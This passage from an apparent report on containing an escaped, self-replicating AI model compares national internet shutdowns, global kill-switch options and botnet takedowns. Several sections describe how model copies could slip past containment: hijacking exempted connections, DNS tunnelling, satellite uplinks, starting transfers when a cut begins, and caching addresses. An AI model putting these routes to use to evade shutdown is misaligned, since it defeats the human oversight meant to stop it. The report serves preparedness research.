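| Iran, January 2026 | 2¼ hours | Under 0.01% of peak traffic | A few approved users, universities for some hours, satellite | 17 days |
| Iran, February to May 2026 | Within a day | Well under 1% of traffic | Approved SIM cards and companies, satellite | 87 days |
| Afghanistan, September 2025 | 20 minutes for two thirds of routes, 2 hours for nearly all | Close to zero | Eight address blocks routed abroad | About 2 days |

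The percentages measure different things. A network can keep its route while carrying no traffic, and 4 per cent of a country's addresses can account for much more or less than 4 per cent of its traffic.

### Why some cuts were faster

Cutting off a country is easier when few companies connect it to the outside internet. Egypt's government needed about five providers to act, while Libya's needed only the state telecoms company, which withdrew 12 of the country's 13 address blocks within minutes on two nights in February 2011. State ownership also avoids the delay that might occur while a private company consults its lawyers. But private operators in Egypt also complied. Corbin reported that Vodafone said the authorities had the legal right to order mobile shutdowns and that it was "obliged to comply".

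Rehearsal also matters. Libya seems to have tested a firewall for an hour and a half before its first shutdown. Two weeks later it cut off the country by filtering alone, leaving every route in place. Iran's main cut took about five hours in 2019 and less than half that in January 2026.

But Iran was still much slower in 2026 than Egypt had been in 2011, even though it had more practice and a more centralised network. This was probably because Iran was trying to keep some users online, which is harder than cutting everyone off. Each provider can withdraw all its routes with a short command, while a filter with exceptions needs rules that distinguish a ministry from a household. A government trying to contain a model could act faster by skipping most exceptions, if it accepted the damage to hospitals and payments.

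### The United States and Germany

Neither the United States nor Germany has a national gateway. The United States has well over 10,000 networks with their own routing policies, and Germany has roughly 2,000. More than a thousand networks, many of them foreign, connect at the DE-CIX exchange in Frankfurt. A German company can pass its traffic to a foreign carrier there without using a German provider. Fibre also crosses Germany's land borders with all nine of its neighbours. American cloud companies own or share undersea cables and move data between continents on private networks.

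Iran in 2019 is therefore a better guide than Egypt, though Iran had far fewer companies to instruct than the United States would. A few dozen large carriers and cloud companies probably carry most of the traffic across the American border. If they had agreed on a procedure in advance and believed the emergency was real, they might stop most of that traffic within hours. Without preparation, their lawyers would first have to decide whether the order was valid, and their engineers would have to work out which connections counted as foreign.

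The smaller networks would take much longer, and they matter because even a few could carry a lot of data abroad. If 1,000 networks have foreign links and 990 comply on the first day, the other ten could together send a terabyte out of the country in 80 seconds, assuming each has a link of ten gigabits per second. Responders would have to find those networks, and some operators might not know that a branch office had its own line abroad.

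Iran had the same difficulty on a small scale. Five of the 15 address blocks belonging to SabaIdea, an Iranian video company, ran through a British content network instead of TIC and stayed reachable throughout the second 2026 shutdown. ArvanCloud, a hosting company that also appeared to stay online, received about 98 per cent of its routes through sites outside Iran. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka also found networks that location databases placed in Iran but that had never been connected through it. Many more companies in Germany or the United States have such arrangements, so a list of "German" addresses would not reliably identify the machines in Germany.

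The two countries do have some advantages. Their governments can call on engineers who run much of the world's internet, and SpaceX, which owns the satellite network Starlink, is an American company. If the model needs data-centre chips, the governments could start with the cloud companies that have them. That would be much quicker than a national shutdown and would probably disconnect a large share of the machines that could run the model.

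### What gets through

Satellite connections are the hardest for a government to cut. A Starlink terminal connects to a satellite, which passes the traffic to a ground station that may be in another country. Starlink has worked in Iran since 2022 without a licence. Iran complained to the Radio Regulations Board, a United Nations body. The board urged Norway, one of the countries responsible for Starlink's registration, to have the terminals disabled, but it can't enforce its decisions, and the service continued. Iran has also jammed the signal in some cities and passed a law that treats using Starlink as espionage, which can carry the death penalty.

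Libya probably jammed satellites too. During its first shutdowns, traffic from Libyan customers of a foreign satellite provider also plunged even though the provider's routes stayed up. A little traffic still got through. Jamming works over a limited area, so a government would need many transmitters or a rough idea of where the terminals were. Ordering the satellite company to cut service would block traffic far more completely, if the government could compel it.

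Phones with a foreign SIM card can connect to masts across the border, usually from within a few kilometres, or from farther away over flat land. The government can't switch those masts off, so it would have to ask its neighbour to do so or jam the signal. A phone can share its connection with a computer, so a copy of the model on a machine near the border could use it.

Exemptions let through more traffic, and they grow over time. In the first days of January's shutdown, almost nothing crossed Iran's border because the system for approving users wasn't ready. By April, the government was giving officials and supporters "white SIM cards" with unfiltered access, and mobile operators were selling a "Pro Internet" service to selected customers. *Iran's Internet Blackout* (Madory, 2026) found traffic orders of magnitude higher than in the January shutdown. People also shared their access, and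 *Internet and Airstrikes* (Madory, 2026) describes a government crackdown on this.

A model could use an exempted connection by breaking into a computer that has one. A bank or ministry with good reason to stay online would be an obvious target. IPinfo (2026) lists state infrastructure, universities and certain cloud providers among the networks that stayed online in Iran. The universities may have been less connected than they appeared, because many of the fake replies that Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka found came from university addresses. Cloud providers are more worrying because they rent out the kind of hardware a model needs.

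Private lines between offices, such as one a bank leases to a branch abroad, can also cross a border without appearing in BGP. Outside observers can't see these lines, so a country that looks completely offline may still have some.

Data can also leak through DNS. During Iran's 2019 shutdown, providers' resolvers still sent lookups abroad. Software can hide small pieces of data in the names it looks up and receive data in the answers. This method is very slow, but an instruction to another copy may be only a few hundred bytes long.

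### Moving weights through the gaps

Monitoring firms normally report leftover traffic as a percentage of normal traffic, so calculating a transfer time also requires the normal amount. The next table uses the earlier transfer formula and assumes a country whose foreign links usually carry one terabit per second. For Egypt, the network researcher Craig Labovitz gave an absolute figure in the mailing-list discussion *Connectivity status for Egypt* (2011), where he reported that traffic had fallen to "a handful of megabits". The table takes this to mean five megabits per second. It also assumes 20 megabits per second for a satellite upload and 100 kilobits per second for DNS.

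| What gets through | 15 GB | 119 GB | 1 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, as in Iran in June 2025 | 1 second | 10 seconds | 80 seconds |
| 1%, more than in Iran in March 2026 | 12 seconds | 95 seconds | 13 minutes |
| 0.01%, more than in Iran on 9 January 2026 | 20 minutes | 2.6 hours | 22 hours |
| One satellite terminal | 100 minutes | 13 hours | 4.6 days |
| All of Egypt's leftover traffic, 2011 | 7 hours | 2 days | 19 days |
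| DNS lookups | 2 weeks | 4 months | 2.5 years |

A copy would rarely get all of a country's leftover capacity, because approved users would be using it and most machines would have no access to it, so the national rows are too pessimistic in that respect. But the links could carry more than the leftover traffic. Noor's lines to the outside world, for example, worked normally for four days and were probably idle for much of the night.

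A shutdown that lets through 1 per cent of traffic would therefore barely slow a model that had found one of the open connections. Even a cut as complete as Iran's in January might delay a one-terabyte transfer by only a day. A single satellite terminal could have sent 18 complete copies during the 87-day shutdown.

The government could make the shutdown more effective by limiting how much data each exempted connection may send. With a limit of one gigabyte a day, a bank could still process payments, but sending a terabyte would take 1,000 connections one day or one connection almost three years. A 15-gigabyte model would still get out in 15 days through one hijacked connection, or in one day through 15. Large uploads are also easier to notice when little other data is crossing the border.

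Limiting how much data can cross the border would not stop copies from coordinating. A thousand one-kilobyte messages total one megabyte, which even the DNS path in the table could carry in 80 seconds. Copies on both sides could stay in touch this way if they had agreed in advance where to look for each other. Egypt's infected machines lost their controller because nobody had given them such a path.

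Copies can also leave while the cut is still under way. Iran's traffic took two and a quarter hours to stop in January. In that time, a server with a one-gigabit-per-second link could have sent a terabyte abroad if its own connection had lasted to the end. The IPv6 withdrawals that morning were public, as were the Afghan providers' warnings to customers. A model that watched for such signs could start its transfer before the cut began.

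### Copies inside the border

Cutting a country's international connections doesn't interrupt traffic within the country. Iran has spent more than a decade building a domestic network, the National Information Network, so that banks, government services and Iranian websites can work without the rest of the internet, and they kept working in most of its shutdowns. During those shutdowns, a copy of the model in one Iranian data centre could have used the network to break into another and send its weights there at full speed.

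The AI worm that Guan and colleagues tested doubled every 1.6 days on average. At that rate, one copy would become about 11 during a shutdown as long as Egypt's and, if there were enough suitable machines, about 1,600 in 17 days. Afghanistan would not have enough, at least for a large model. A copy confined to the United States would still have access to the world's largest supply of AI chips. Cutting off the United States would mainly protect other countries, and only from copies that hadn't already left.

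To stop the model from spreading within the country, a government would also have to disconnect its own networks from each other. Iran came close to this in January 2026, apparently by accident. Filterwatch (2026) reports that domestic networks and phone services failed along with the foreign connections. Approved services on the domestic network began to recover on about 18 January, a week before the wider reopening. Even with a domestic cut, copies could still spread between servers in the same data centre. The cut would also make it harder for responders to reach each other or the machines they are looking for.

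## Cutting off the whole internet

Once copies are running in many countries, disconnecting one country protects the others only from the copies inside that country. Governments could then try to cut connections everywhere at once. Nobody has done this, even by accident, so any estimate has to be based on how the internet works and how much equipment people would need to switch off.

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, studied the question for RAND. He assumed an extreme scenario in which an AI had spread around the world, could keep going without human maintainers and was about to cause a catastrophe. He considered only responses that could work worldwide and that the United States could carry out alone at short notice, which excluded more local measures such as cutting the power to data centres.

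Besides an internet shutdown, Vermeer considered exploding nuclear weapons in space so that the electromagnetic pulse would damage electronics on the ground. Covering the mainland United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and buildings would shield many computers. Another nuclear power might also mistake the explosions for an attack and strike back. Vermeer thinks AI programs that hunt the rogue copies, or use up the computing power they need, are more likely to work. But such programs are still speculative and could get out of control. They would also need a working network to reach the copies, so responders would have to release them before shutting down the internet.

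He describes three ways governments could shut down the internet, separately or together: withdrawing the largest carriers' routes, disabling the DNS root servers, and disconnecting exchange points and undersea cables. At best, these measures would contain the model, and people would still have to organise the removal of its copies without the internet.

### Withdrawing the largest carriers' routes

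The largest carriers, known as Tier 1 networks, can reach the whole internet without paying anyone, because they exchange traffic with each other for free. Most other networks pay for access to them, directly or through another carrier. If every Tier 1 network withdrew all its routes at once, a provider in Madrid would lose its path to a host in Virginia unless the two had some other connection. Vermeer expects that nearly the entire internet would become unreachable.

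Other networks' routers would then switch to any remaining backup paths. Vermeer suggests a more disruptive version, in which carriers filter out all routes and ignore their neighbours' withdrawals, as CenturyLink's routers did by accident in 2020.

For either version to work, the US government would have to control nearly all Tier 1 networks at once, and those networks would have to stop traffic quickly once it had control. The speed is plausible, since CenturyLink lost most of its routes in under 15 minutes. Getting control would be much harder. No official list of Tier 1 networks exists, and Vermeer thinks most of them are probably based outside the United States. He also expects monitoring systems to detect such a large change, which could lead other networks to reverse or filter it automatically.

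The plan also assumes that the AI couldn't find fast paths through smaller networks. Vermeer finds this assumption especially doubtful because a highly capable AI might set up new routes through systems it controlled. But a copy on a rented server can't create a route between two networks unless it takes over routers in both and the networks are physically linked. People seem more likely than the AI to build new routes.

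To make the internet completely unreachable, every autonomous system would have to withdraw its routes. Huston (2026), in *BGP in 2025*, counted 77,900 of these systems in January 2026, and APNIC's *IPv4 Routing Table Report* (2026) gives 77,844 for the end of that month, so Vermeer's figure of about 200,000 is far too high. Of the networks in Huston's count, 11,400 carry traffic for others. They normally do this only for paying customers, but that is a commercial choice that an operator can change in the router's settings. If the Tier 1 networks stopped carrying traffic, thousands of companies with angry customers would have good reason to start carrying each other's. They could probably restore many connections within hours or days, unless their own governments ordered them not to.

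Some traffic doesn't need the Tier 1 networks. Large cloud and content companies often have direct links to the providers that serve homes. Traffic inside a single network would also continue, and some networks are very large. Amazon's main network announces about 5 per cent of all the IPv4 addresses in Huston's data. Two copies of the model in different Amazon data centres might be able to exchange weights over the company's own lines throughout the shutdown.

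### Disabling the DNS root

If all the root servers stopped answering, resolvers would eventually be unable to find the servers for .com, .org and every other ending, and domain names would stop working. Twelve organisations run the root servers, which have 13 names. Each name covers machines at many sites that share one address, and a query goes to whichever site is closest in routing terms. Vermeer counts nearly 2,000 of these sites, and Make Tech Easier reports 2,003 on 11 August 2026.

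Nine of the 12 operators, including NASA and the US Army, have their headquarters in the United States. The other three are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Vermeer thinks this may make a DNS cut more practical than a BGP cut, but the United States would need all 12.

Shutting down only the nine American operators would probably achieve very little. A resolver that gets no answer from one root server tries another, and much resolver software comes with the full list of addresses built in, according to IANA's *Root Name Servers*. The three foreign operators could keep lookups working if they could handle the extra queries. According to the *Root Server System 2026 Technical Diversity Report* (2026), the operators use varied software, hardware and procedures so that a single failure does less damage. That variety would make it harder to switch them all off with one command.

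Even if all 12 complied, most names would keep working for about a day, because resolvers store the answers they receive. The root's records for the .com servers, for example, are valid for two days. If resolvers had fetched them at evenly spread times, half of the stored records would expire within a day and the rest within two. Vermeer expects most lookups to fail after a day, which may be slightly too soon. APNIC's *Rolling the root key* (2026) notes that the official lifetimes are only guidelines and that resolvers sometimes apply their own. Some resolvers also use expired records when they can't get fresh ones. A resolver's operator can also load a copy of the whole root file, which is only a couple of megabytes, and do without the root servers.

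If copies doubled every two hours, a one-day delay would allow 12 doublings, so one copy could become about 4,000 if it found the hardware. If they doubled every 1.6 days, which is Guan's average, the number would grow by only about half during the same delay.

A model could also do without domain names by storing the numerical addresses itself. An IPv4 address takes up four bytes, so a list of 75,000 machines fits in 300 kilobytes, and copies could send each other corrections when an address changed. Vermeer expects a clever AI to manage this, and it wouldn't need to be very clever, since file-sharing programs have long kept lists of each other's numerical addresses.

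A DNS cut would still cause a model some trouble. Agents normally use domain names to rent servers, move money and download software, and some of Palisade's agents fetched weights from Hugging Face. But the model could look up the addresses it needed during the day before names stopped working, which most hospitals and shops would not do.

### The keys behind routes and names

*Internet Kill Switches Demystified* (Rothenberger, Asoni and colleagues, 2017) examines a way to disconnect networks without controlling their equipment. Security systems for routing and naming depend on cryptographic keys, and a few organisations hold the most important ones. Whoever controls those keys can make other networks distrust genuine routes or names.

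For routing, the system is the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), which holds the signed records of who may announce which addresses. Five regional registries are at the top of it. Rothenberger and colleagues looked mainly at BGPsec, an extension of BGP in which each network also signs the path. If a registry revoked a network's certificate, every network using BGPsec would reject that network's routes. Rothenberger and colleagues assumed that all networks used BGPsec and that none could fall back on ordinary BGP.

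In 2017, only about 6 per cent of address blocks had a signed RPKI record. By 31 January 2026, 59 per cent of the blocks in APNIC's report (610,651 of 1,030,983) had a valid one. *RPKI's 2025 Year in Review* (Snijders, 2026) found records naming 52,661 networks at the end of 2025, 11 per cent more than a year earlier.

Few networks, however, have adopted BGPsec. Vermeer cites a 2022 survey of network operators interested in routing security, in which only 15 per cent had reviewed or tested an early version. When Snijders wrote, about 0.5 per cent of networks had another kind of record, which lists a network's providers so that other networks can detect some false paths.

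With the records in use today, a registry that wanted to disconnect a customer would have to replace the customer's correct record with one that named a different network. Routers that check the records would then reject the real route because it contradicts the new record. Deleting the record would not be enough, because networks normally still accept a route that has no record. Registries could replace records for many customers, since they often manage the customers' keys.

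Operators typically fetch new records every one to 24 hours, so the cut would take up to a day to spread. It might end much sooner than Rothenberger and colleagues estimated, because an operator that saw thousands of routes disappear could turn off the check. Growing use of RPKI has made this kind of cut more powerful than in 2017, but probably only for the hours before engineers understood what was happening. Also, only one of the five registries, ARIN, is in the United States, and it mainly serves North America, so forcing it to falsify its records would mostly disconnect American networks.

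DNS has a similar system, DNSSEC, which adds signatures to the answers. Resolvers that check these signatures trust a single root key. If someone signed the root with a key they didn't know, these resolvers would reject its records, and their lookups would fail as stored records expired. In 2017, resolvers checked the answers to about 13 per cent of queries. Vermeer, using a 2023 measurement, still thought adoption was too low for this to be worth examining.

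A planned change of the root key in October 2026 shows how much preparation a harmless change requires. ICANN, which manages the key, first published the new one on 11 January 2025, because resolvers must see a key for 30 days before they trust it automatically. According to IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*, the new key has signed the root since 11 October 2026. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) reports that the change went as planned, although it affected some systems. Without such notice, lookups would fail at nearly every resolver that checks signatures until its staff installed the new key or turned off the checks. Resolvers that don't check signatures would continue as before.

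### Disconnecting exchange points and cables

Physically disconnecting exchange points and undersea cables would stop traffic on those paths regardless of how routers were configured. Undersea cables reportedly carry more than 99 per cent of the traffic between continents. Vermeer puts the number of active or planned cables at over 600 in early 2025, and cites counts of exchange points ranging from over 1,000 to over 1,500. Burdette (2026), in *How Many Submarine Cables Are There, Anyway?*, counted 607 cables in service and another 102 planned in September 2026. TeleGeography (2026), a telecoms research firm, published a map in March 2026 showing 1,893 landing stations.

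Staff at a landing station can switch off a cable's equipment and turn it on again later. Cutting the cable at sea is harder to undo, because a repair crew has to join each glass fibre individually. If every station on the map needed two people, the shutdown would take nearly 3,800 people, not counting those needed at exchange points. Vermeer also expects that it would require thousands of people at hundreds of sites, along with almost unanimous international agreement. He considers it physically impossible to disconnect the entire internet quickly enough to be useful.

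The United States could reach only a small part of this equipment. In an undated count, TeleGeography found 596 cables in service, 96 of which landed in the United States. The other 500 connect countries that could keep exchanging traffic without it.

A partial cut would be more practical. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt well over half of all internet traffic. The largest exchanges include those in São Paulo, Frankfurt, Amsterdam, London and Ashburn, Virginia. He also cites an estimate that in 2016, 50 to 70 per cent of internet traffic passed through data centres in Loudoun County, which includes Ashburn. That estimate is a decade old and counts all traffic through the data centres, including traffic on private links that would keep working without the exchanges.

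On 7 July 2025, a fire broke out in Cairo's Ramses exchange, where most of Egypt's undersea cables led in 2011. Huston reports that it killed four people, disrupted internet and phone services and halted trading on the stock exchange. In his worldwide routing data, the fire appears as a disturbance involving four Egyptian networks.

Disconnecting the busiest places would slow transfers but not stop them, because overland lines would still connect countries on the same continent and satellites would carry some traffic between continents.

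### What agreements made beforehand could change

Much of Vermeer's pessimism comes from his assumption that the United States acts alone and at short notice. He thinks planning with other countries before a crisis could create more options, including quick local, regional and national responses that would do less damage than a worldwide shutdown.

| What responders cut | The United States alone | With agreements made beforehand |
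|---|---|---|
| Largest carriers' routes | Only the Tier 1 networks it can compel | All Tier 1 networks, if smaller ones agree not to replace their routes |
| DNS root | Nine of 12 operators, with little effect | All 12, after a delay of one to two days |
| RPKI records | One of five registries | All five, until operators turn off the check |
| Undersea cables | 96 of 596 | Every cable that lands in a participating country, but not land lines or satellites |

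Agreements would help most with the carriers, where people cause much of the delay. Governments and carriers could agree in advance on who may give the order, how a carrier confirms that it is genuine and which commands engineers should run, and then rehearse. If this let them act in two days instead of two weeks, and copies doubled every 1.6 days, the number of copies would grow to 2.4 times its starting level instead of about 430 times. Two days would still be far too long if copies doubled every two hours.

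Even if 99 per cent of the networks in Huston's count complied, 779 would stay online, and some of those would have links to each other. A country that stayed connected could keep trading while others bore the cost, so governments would want to check that everyone had complied. They could watch each other's routes and traffic from outside, though Iran's shutdowns in 2026 showed how misleading those signals can be.

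A single switch for the whole internet would be dangerous to build. Rothenberger and colleagues warn that central points of control give attackers a way to shut down other people's networks, and recommend decentralised designs. A model that can break into companies might trigger the switch or disable it before responders could use it. It would be safer for each operator to control its own equipment and for operators to agree only on the shutdown signal and procedure.

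Governments could also prepare to disconnect only the machines that can run the model, rather than all 77,900 networks. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, a 2025 paper by Barnett, Scher and Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists emergency measures of this kind. Investigators would trace the hardware a rogue AI was using, for instance through its internet addresses. Cloud companies, financial services and online job platforms would verify their customers' identities to make it harder for the AI to get more computing power and money. The paper also suggests fail-safes for power grids and stock markets and, as a last resort, shutting down parts of the grid.

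Barnett and colleagues think a model running only in data centres would be fairly simple to shut down, provided responders knew which ones. They see no technological obstacle to tracking shipments of AI chips or inspecting data centres. Chips that securely report their own location are much less ready.

Barnett (2026) adds in *The Closing Window* that most AI chips, weighted by performance, are still in relatively few large data centres, but that the number elsewhere is growing. He recommends locating existing chips, requiring new ones to report their location at all times, and encouraging small customers to rent chips through the cloud instead of buying them. These proposals are meant mainly to let governments restrain AI development, but they would also give responders a shorter and more accurate list of places to disconnect. Many homes and businesses could then stay online, although services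 hosted in the same data centres would be disrupted.

A few missing entries on such a list could matter a lot. Barnett notes that a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 processors to train but only a few to run. One small hidden cluster could therefore keep a copy running. He thinks the release of a dangerous model that can copy itself would be almost impossible to reverse, and doubts that even the extreme measures Vermeer studied would be enough.

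International inspections might find some of the hidden clusters. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite their deep distrust of each other. He thinks leaders are unlikely to accept similar inspections of AI chips today, but might if they believed the danger was serious enough.

Chip registers and data-centre inspections would do little against a small model that runs on TV boxes and other home devices. Barnett and colleagues say the technology for monitoring or restricting consumer hardware is far from ready, and they don't know whether anyone could shut down an AI that had spread widely across personal computers. Responders would have to find the infected devices and disconnect or clean them, much as police and security companies do with botnets.

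## Removing copies from hijacked machines

Since the late 2000s, police and security companies have taken dozens of botnets away from the criminals who ran them, including some with more than a million machines. A takedown usually contains the botnet, but in most cases the malicious software has stayed on the machines and their owners have had to delete it, which takes much longer.

### The steps of a takedown

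Investigators start by mapping the botnet. They infect a computer of their own, work out how the botnet's software receives commands and record every address it contacts. Internet providers can then look for other customers whose machines contact the same addresses. If infected machines also exchange messages with each other, investigators can write a program that poses as one of them and requests each machine's list of others. This program can't contact machines behind home routers, so investigators have to wait for those machines to contact it.

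Even a good map gives only a rough count of infected machines, because home internet addresses change and a whole office can share one. McAfee's *Update on the Beebone Botnet Takedown* (2015) warns that 34,000 addresses a day contacting its sinkhole, a server that defenders use to receive a botnet's traffic, did not mean 34,000 infected computers. Published counts for Sality, a botnet that American and European authorities disrupted in August 2026, differ widely. Kapko's *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run* (2026) reports that Sality infected more than 11 million devices. The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026) reports that 11 million internet addresses were linked to the botnet, which had up to a million machines at its peak. About 15,000 machines were left when the authorities acted.

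Investigators then look for something all the machines depend on, such as a few command servers or a list of domain names, and ask a court for permission to take it over. They usually do this in secret, since operators who heard about it would move. In 2014, the US government obtained civil and criminal orders in Pittsburgh to act against GameOver Zeus, a botnet that stole banking passwords. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *International Law Enforcement Sinkhole GameOver Zeus and CryptoLocker Botnets*, the orders let the FBI cut the links between infected computers, redirect them to government servers and pass the victims' addresses to national response teams.

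On the chosen day, police seize servers while registries hand over domain names. They try to do all of this at once, because one working command server can send the infected machines a list of replacement servers. The machines keep checking for orders, but they now connect to the sinkhole, which records their addresses and sends none. Internet providers use those records to warn the owners.

The seizure may take only a day, but preparing for it takes much longer. CrowdStrike's *GameOver* (2014) describes months of technical and legal work before the GameOver Zeus takedown. Kapko reports that police work on Sality went back to 2017. The fastest recent example is NetNut, a service that rented out home internet connections. *FBI Seizes NetNut Proxy Platform, Popa Botnet* (Krebs, 2026) reports that the FBI seized hundreds of its domains about two weeks after three security firms linked it to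 a botnet of at least two million devices. The FBI may have started work well before the firms made that link.

If the number of copies doubled every three days, it would double 30 times in three months, enough in principle to reach every machine able to run the model. Responders would probably have to start removing copies before they had found them all, using court orders and contacts they had arranged in advance.

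### Command servers, generated names and peers

The simplest botnets have the addresses of their command servers written into the program. Defenders can cut off every hijacked machine by seizing all of those servers. This gets harder as operators add servers in more countries, and if one survives, it can send the machines the addresses of new servers.

Other botnets generate new domain names every day. The malware on each machine feeds the date into a formula, so every machine produces the same list, and the operators need to register only one name to regain control. Defenders have to block or register every name on each day's list for as long as machines stay infected.

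The Conficker worm, which appeared in November 2008, at first generated 250 domain names a day. Security companies and domain registries formed the Conficker Working Group to block them. The worm's creators responded with a version that, from 1 April 2009, generated 50,000 names a day across more than a hundred top-level domains. Each infected machine tried 500 of these names at random each day. If the creators had controlled one name for one day, about 1% of infected machines would have tried it. Controlling one name a day for a month would have reached about a quarter of them.

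Defenders therefore needed registries around the world to cooperate every day. ICANN's *Conficker Summary and Review* also records that the new version began using peer-to-peer connections, which gave the worm's authors a second way to reach infected machines that blocking domain names did not stop.

In a peer-to-peer botnet, each machine has a list of others and passes orders on to them, so there is no central server to seize. CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) explains how the security company disrupted one such botnet, Sality. It relied on "super peers", infected machines that anyone on the internet could contact. Every 40 minutes, each machine checked whether the super peers on its list still answered, and it eventually removed those that didn't.

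Sality accepted any machine that answered correctly, without checking who ran it. CrowdStrike joined the network, made machines delete the real super peers from their lists, and replaced them with its own sinkholes. It dealt with the super peers first. Most of the other machines were behind routers or firewalls, and they lost their lists when they next contacted a sinkhole. Sality's operator couldn't fix the weakness because the program spread by attaching itself to other files and couldn't update itself. A new version would have had to compete with the old one for the same files.

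Machines infected with Sality would run a file sent through the botnet only if it had the operator's digital signature. CrowdStrike could isolate these machines without having the signing key, but it would have needed the key to send them an uninstaller through the botnet. The malicious programs already on the machines remain active, and Sality can still spread when people share infected files.

| Design | What defenders have to take over | How operators can regain control |
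|---|---|---|
| Fixed command servers | Every server | Through one surviving server |
| Names generated daily | Every name, every day | By registering one missed name |
| Peer to peer | The lists of peers on the machines | Through machines that still know a real peer |

Some newer botnets keep the address of their command server on a blockchain, a public record with copies on thousands of computers. An operator adds an entry with a new address, and the infected machines read it. No court can seize the record, because no single company holds it. Google disrupted Glupteba, a botnet of Windows computers, in 2021 and expected its operators to try to regain control this way, according to Google's *Disrupting the Glupteba operation*. Cutting a machine's internet connection stops this method, since the machine can no longer read new entries.

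### How quickly owners clean their machines

GameOver Zeus combined two of these designs, using peer-to-peer links with generated domain names as a backup. The law firm Hunton (2014) cites estimates that it had infected between 500,000 and a million computers, a quarter of them in the United States. Defenders took it over on 30 May 2014. In a status report that July, the U.S. Department of Justice told the court that all or nearly all of the active infected machines were contacting only the government's server. Owners and internet providers had reduced the number of infected machines by 31 per cent in about six weeks.

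That is fast compared with the cleanup of Conficker. The Conficker Working Group kept the worm's creators from using their botnet, but considered its failure to clean the infected machines its biggest shortcoming. More than five million machines were still infected when the group's report came out in January 2011 (Chapman, 2011, *Headless Conficker worm lives in computers*).

*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) used sinkhole records to track how many machines stayed infected after defenders took control of the botnet. Six years later, nearly a million were still infected, although the attackers had abandoned them. In the median country, the number of infected machines fell by 37 per cent a year. At that rate, it would fall by about 5 per cent in six weeks, by half in about 18 months, and to a thousandth of its original level in about 15 years.

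Several countries, including Germany, Australia and Ireland, had set up national centres to help owners clean their computers. Asghari and colleagues found no evidence that these centres made a difference to Conficker. Two factors explained much of the variation between countries: how developed their technology was and how many people used unlicensed software, which often doesn't receive security updates. The Register reports that about 284,000 of the Conficker machines also had GameOver Zeus. Some people apparently never clean their computers, however many warnings their provider receives.

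The two rates are hard to compare. GameOver Zeus stole money, so victims had more reason to act, and its figure covers the first few weeks, when the most careful owners respond. A model that filled a computer's memory might also get the owner's attention. But responders could not count on owners to remove even most copies in the time a model needs to spread.

### Uninstalling software remotely

Defenders who control a botnet's command channel can sometimes order the infected machines to delete the malicious program. Police in eight countries did this with Emotet, which arrived in email attachments and installed other criminals' programs for a fee. They took over its servers in January 2021, after about two years of preparation. Emotet had infected 1.6 million computers in the previous nine months. German police used the servers to send out a replacement program that deleted Emotet on 25 April.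 The three-month delay gave organisations time to look for other malware that Emotet had installed.

The FBI used a similar method in August 2023 against Qakbot, which had infected more than 700,000 computers. According to KEYT, a Californian broadcaster, the FBI redirected the botnet's traffic through its own servers, which sent the infected machines a command to download an uninstaller. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* states that the operation did not remove other malware from the machines or access their owners' files.

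Deleting a program from someone's computer requires more legal authority than redirecting the computer's traffic. In 2011 an American court let the FBI send a stop command to machines infected with Coreflood, but the FBI sought owners' written consent before uninstalling anything. Since December 2016, Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure has let one judge issue a warrant to search hijacked computers remotely if they are in five or more judicial districts. The FBI has since used such warrants to delete malicious programs without asking the owners first. For many machines abroad, the FBI depends on foreign police. In the Emotet case, foreign officers sent out the program that replaced the malware.

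Rule 41 might not cover an escaped model, because a warrant of this kind requires an investigation into a particular computer crime, which American law defines as something a person does knowingly or intentionally. Investigators would have a suspect if a criminal had released the model, but they might not if it had escaped by accident, and no court has decided whether a model's own break-ins would be enough for a warrant. Investigators could still ask owners for consent, which is practical for a few hundred companies but not for a million households.

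Mozi is the clearest example of a peer-to-peer botnet that was stopped by a command sent to the infected machines. It had infected hundreds of thousands of home routers, video recorders and other devices. In August 2023 its activity collapsed in India and, about a week later, in China. Somebody had sent the devices an update that stopped the original program, replaced it and closed some of the ways into the device. The update carried a valid signature, so whoever sent it had the creators' private key. The sender may have been the creators, or Chinese police who had forced them to cooperate.

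The update did not reach every device. More than two years later, infected devices were still exchanging messages, scanning for targets and spreading Mozi, although nobody seemed to be maintaining it.

### Botnets that came back

The TrickBot malware had infected more than a million devices since 2016, according to Microsoft (2020). In October 2020 Microsoft obtained a court order against it, arguing among other things that the malware infringed its copyright. Microsoft and its partners feared that criminals would use the botnet to disrupt the American election with ransomware, which locks computers until the victim pays.

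Microsoft's *An update on disruption of Trickbot* (2020) reports that by 18 October the company had disabled 62 of the 69 main servers it first identified. The operators tried to add 59 more, and Microsoft disabled all but one. In total, it disabled 120 of 128 servers, or 94 per cent. But this counts only the servers Microsoft knew about, and a few surviving servers can keep many infected machines under control.

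TechTarget reports that the security firm Intel 471 saw a new version of TrickBot in early November, about three weeks after the court order. Criminals linked to TrickBot also continued their ransomware attacks with a second program, BazarLoader. In November 2021, ten months after the police seized Emotet's servers, computers infected with TrickBot began to install a new version of Emotet. The police had removed Emotet from the infected computers, but its remaining authors still had the code, and they used TrickBot to infect new computers.

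Qakbot's operators also adapted. The U.S. Department of Justice charged their alleged leader, Rustam Gallyamov, in 2025, and the FBI accused him of finding other ways to supply ransomware gangs after the takedown. Moobot was active again after a court-authorised operation removed it from hundreds of routers in early 2024. Lake (2026), in *Open Directory Exposes Moobot Source Code and Ongoing Activity*, reports that researchers found an exposed server containing its source code and records of new attacks.

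GameOver Zeus recovered less well. A successor appeared within six weeks, but it had dropped the peer-to-peer design and stayed much smaller. Conficker's operators never regained control. Takedowns seem to last when they cut off nearly every machine and keep the operators out afterwards. Arrests would also help, since most of these botnets recovered because their operators were free to rebuild them. An escaped model would be its own operator, so any surviving copy could try to rebuild.

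### Home devices in 2025 and 2026

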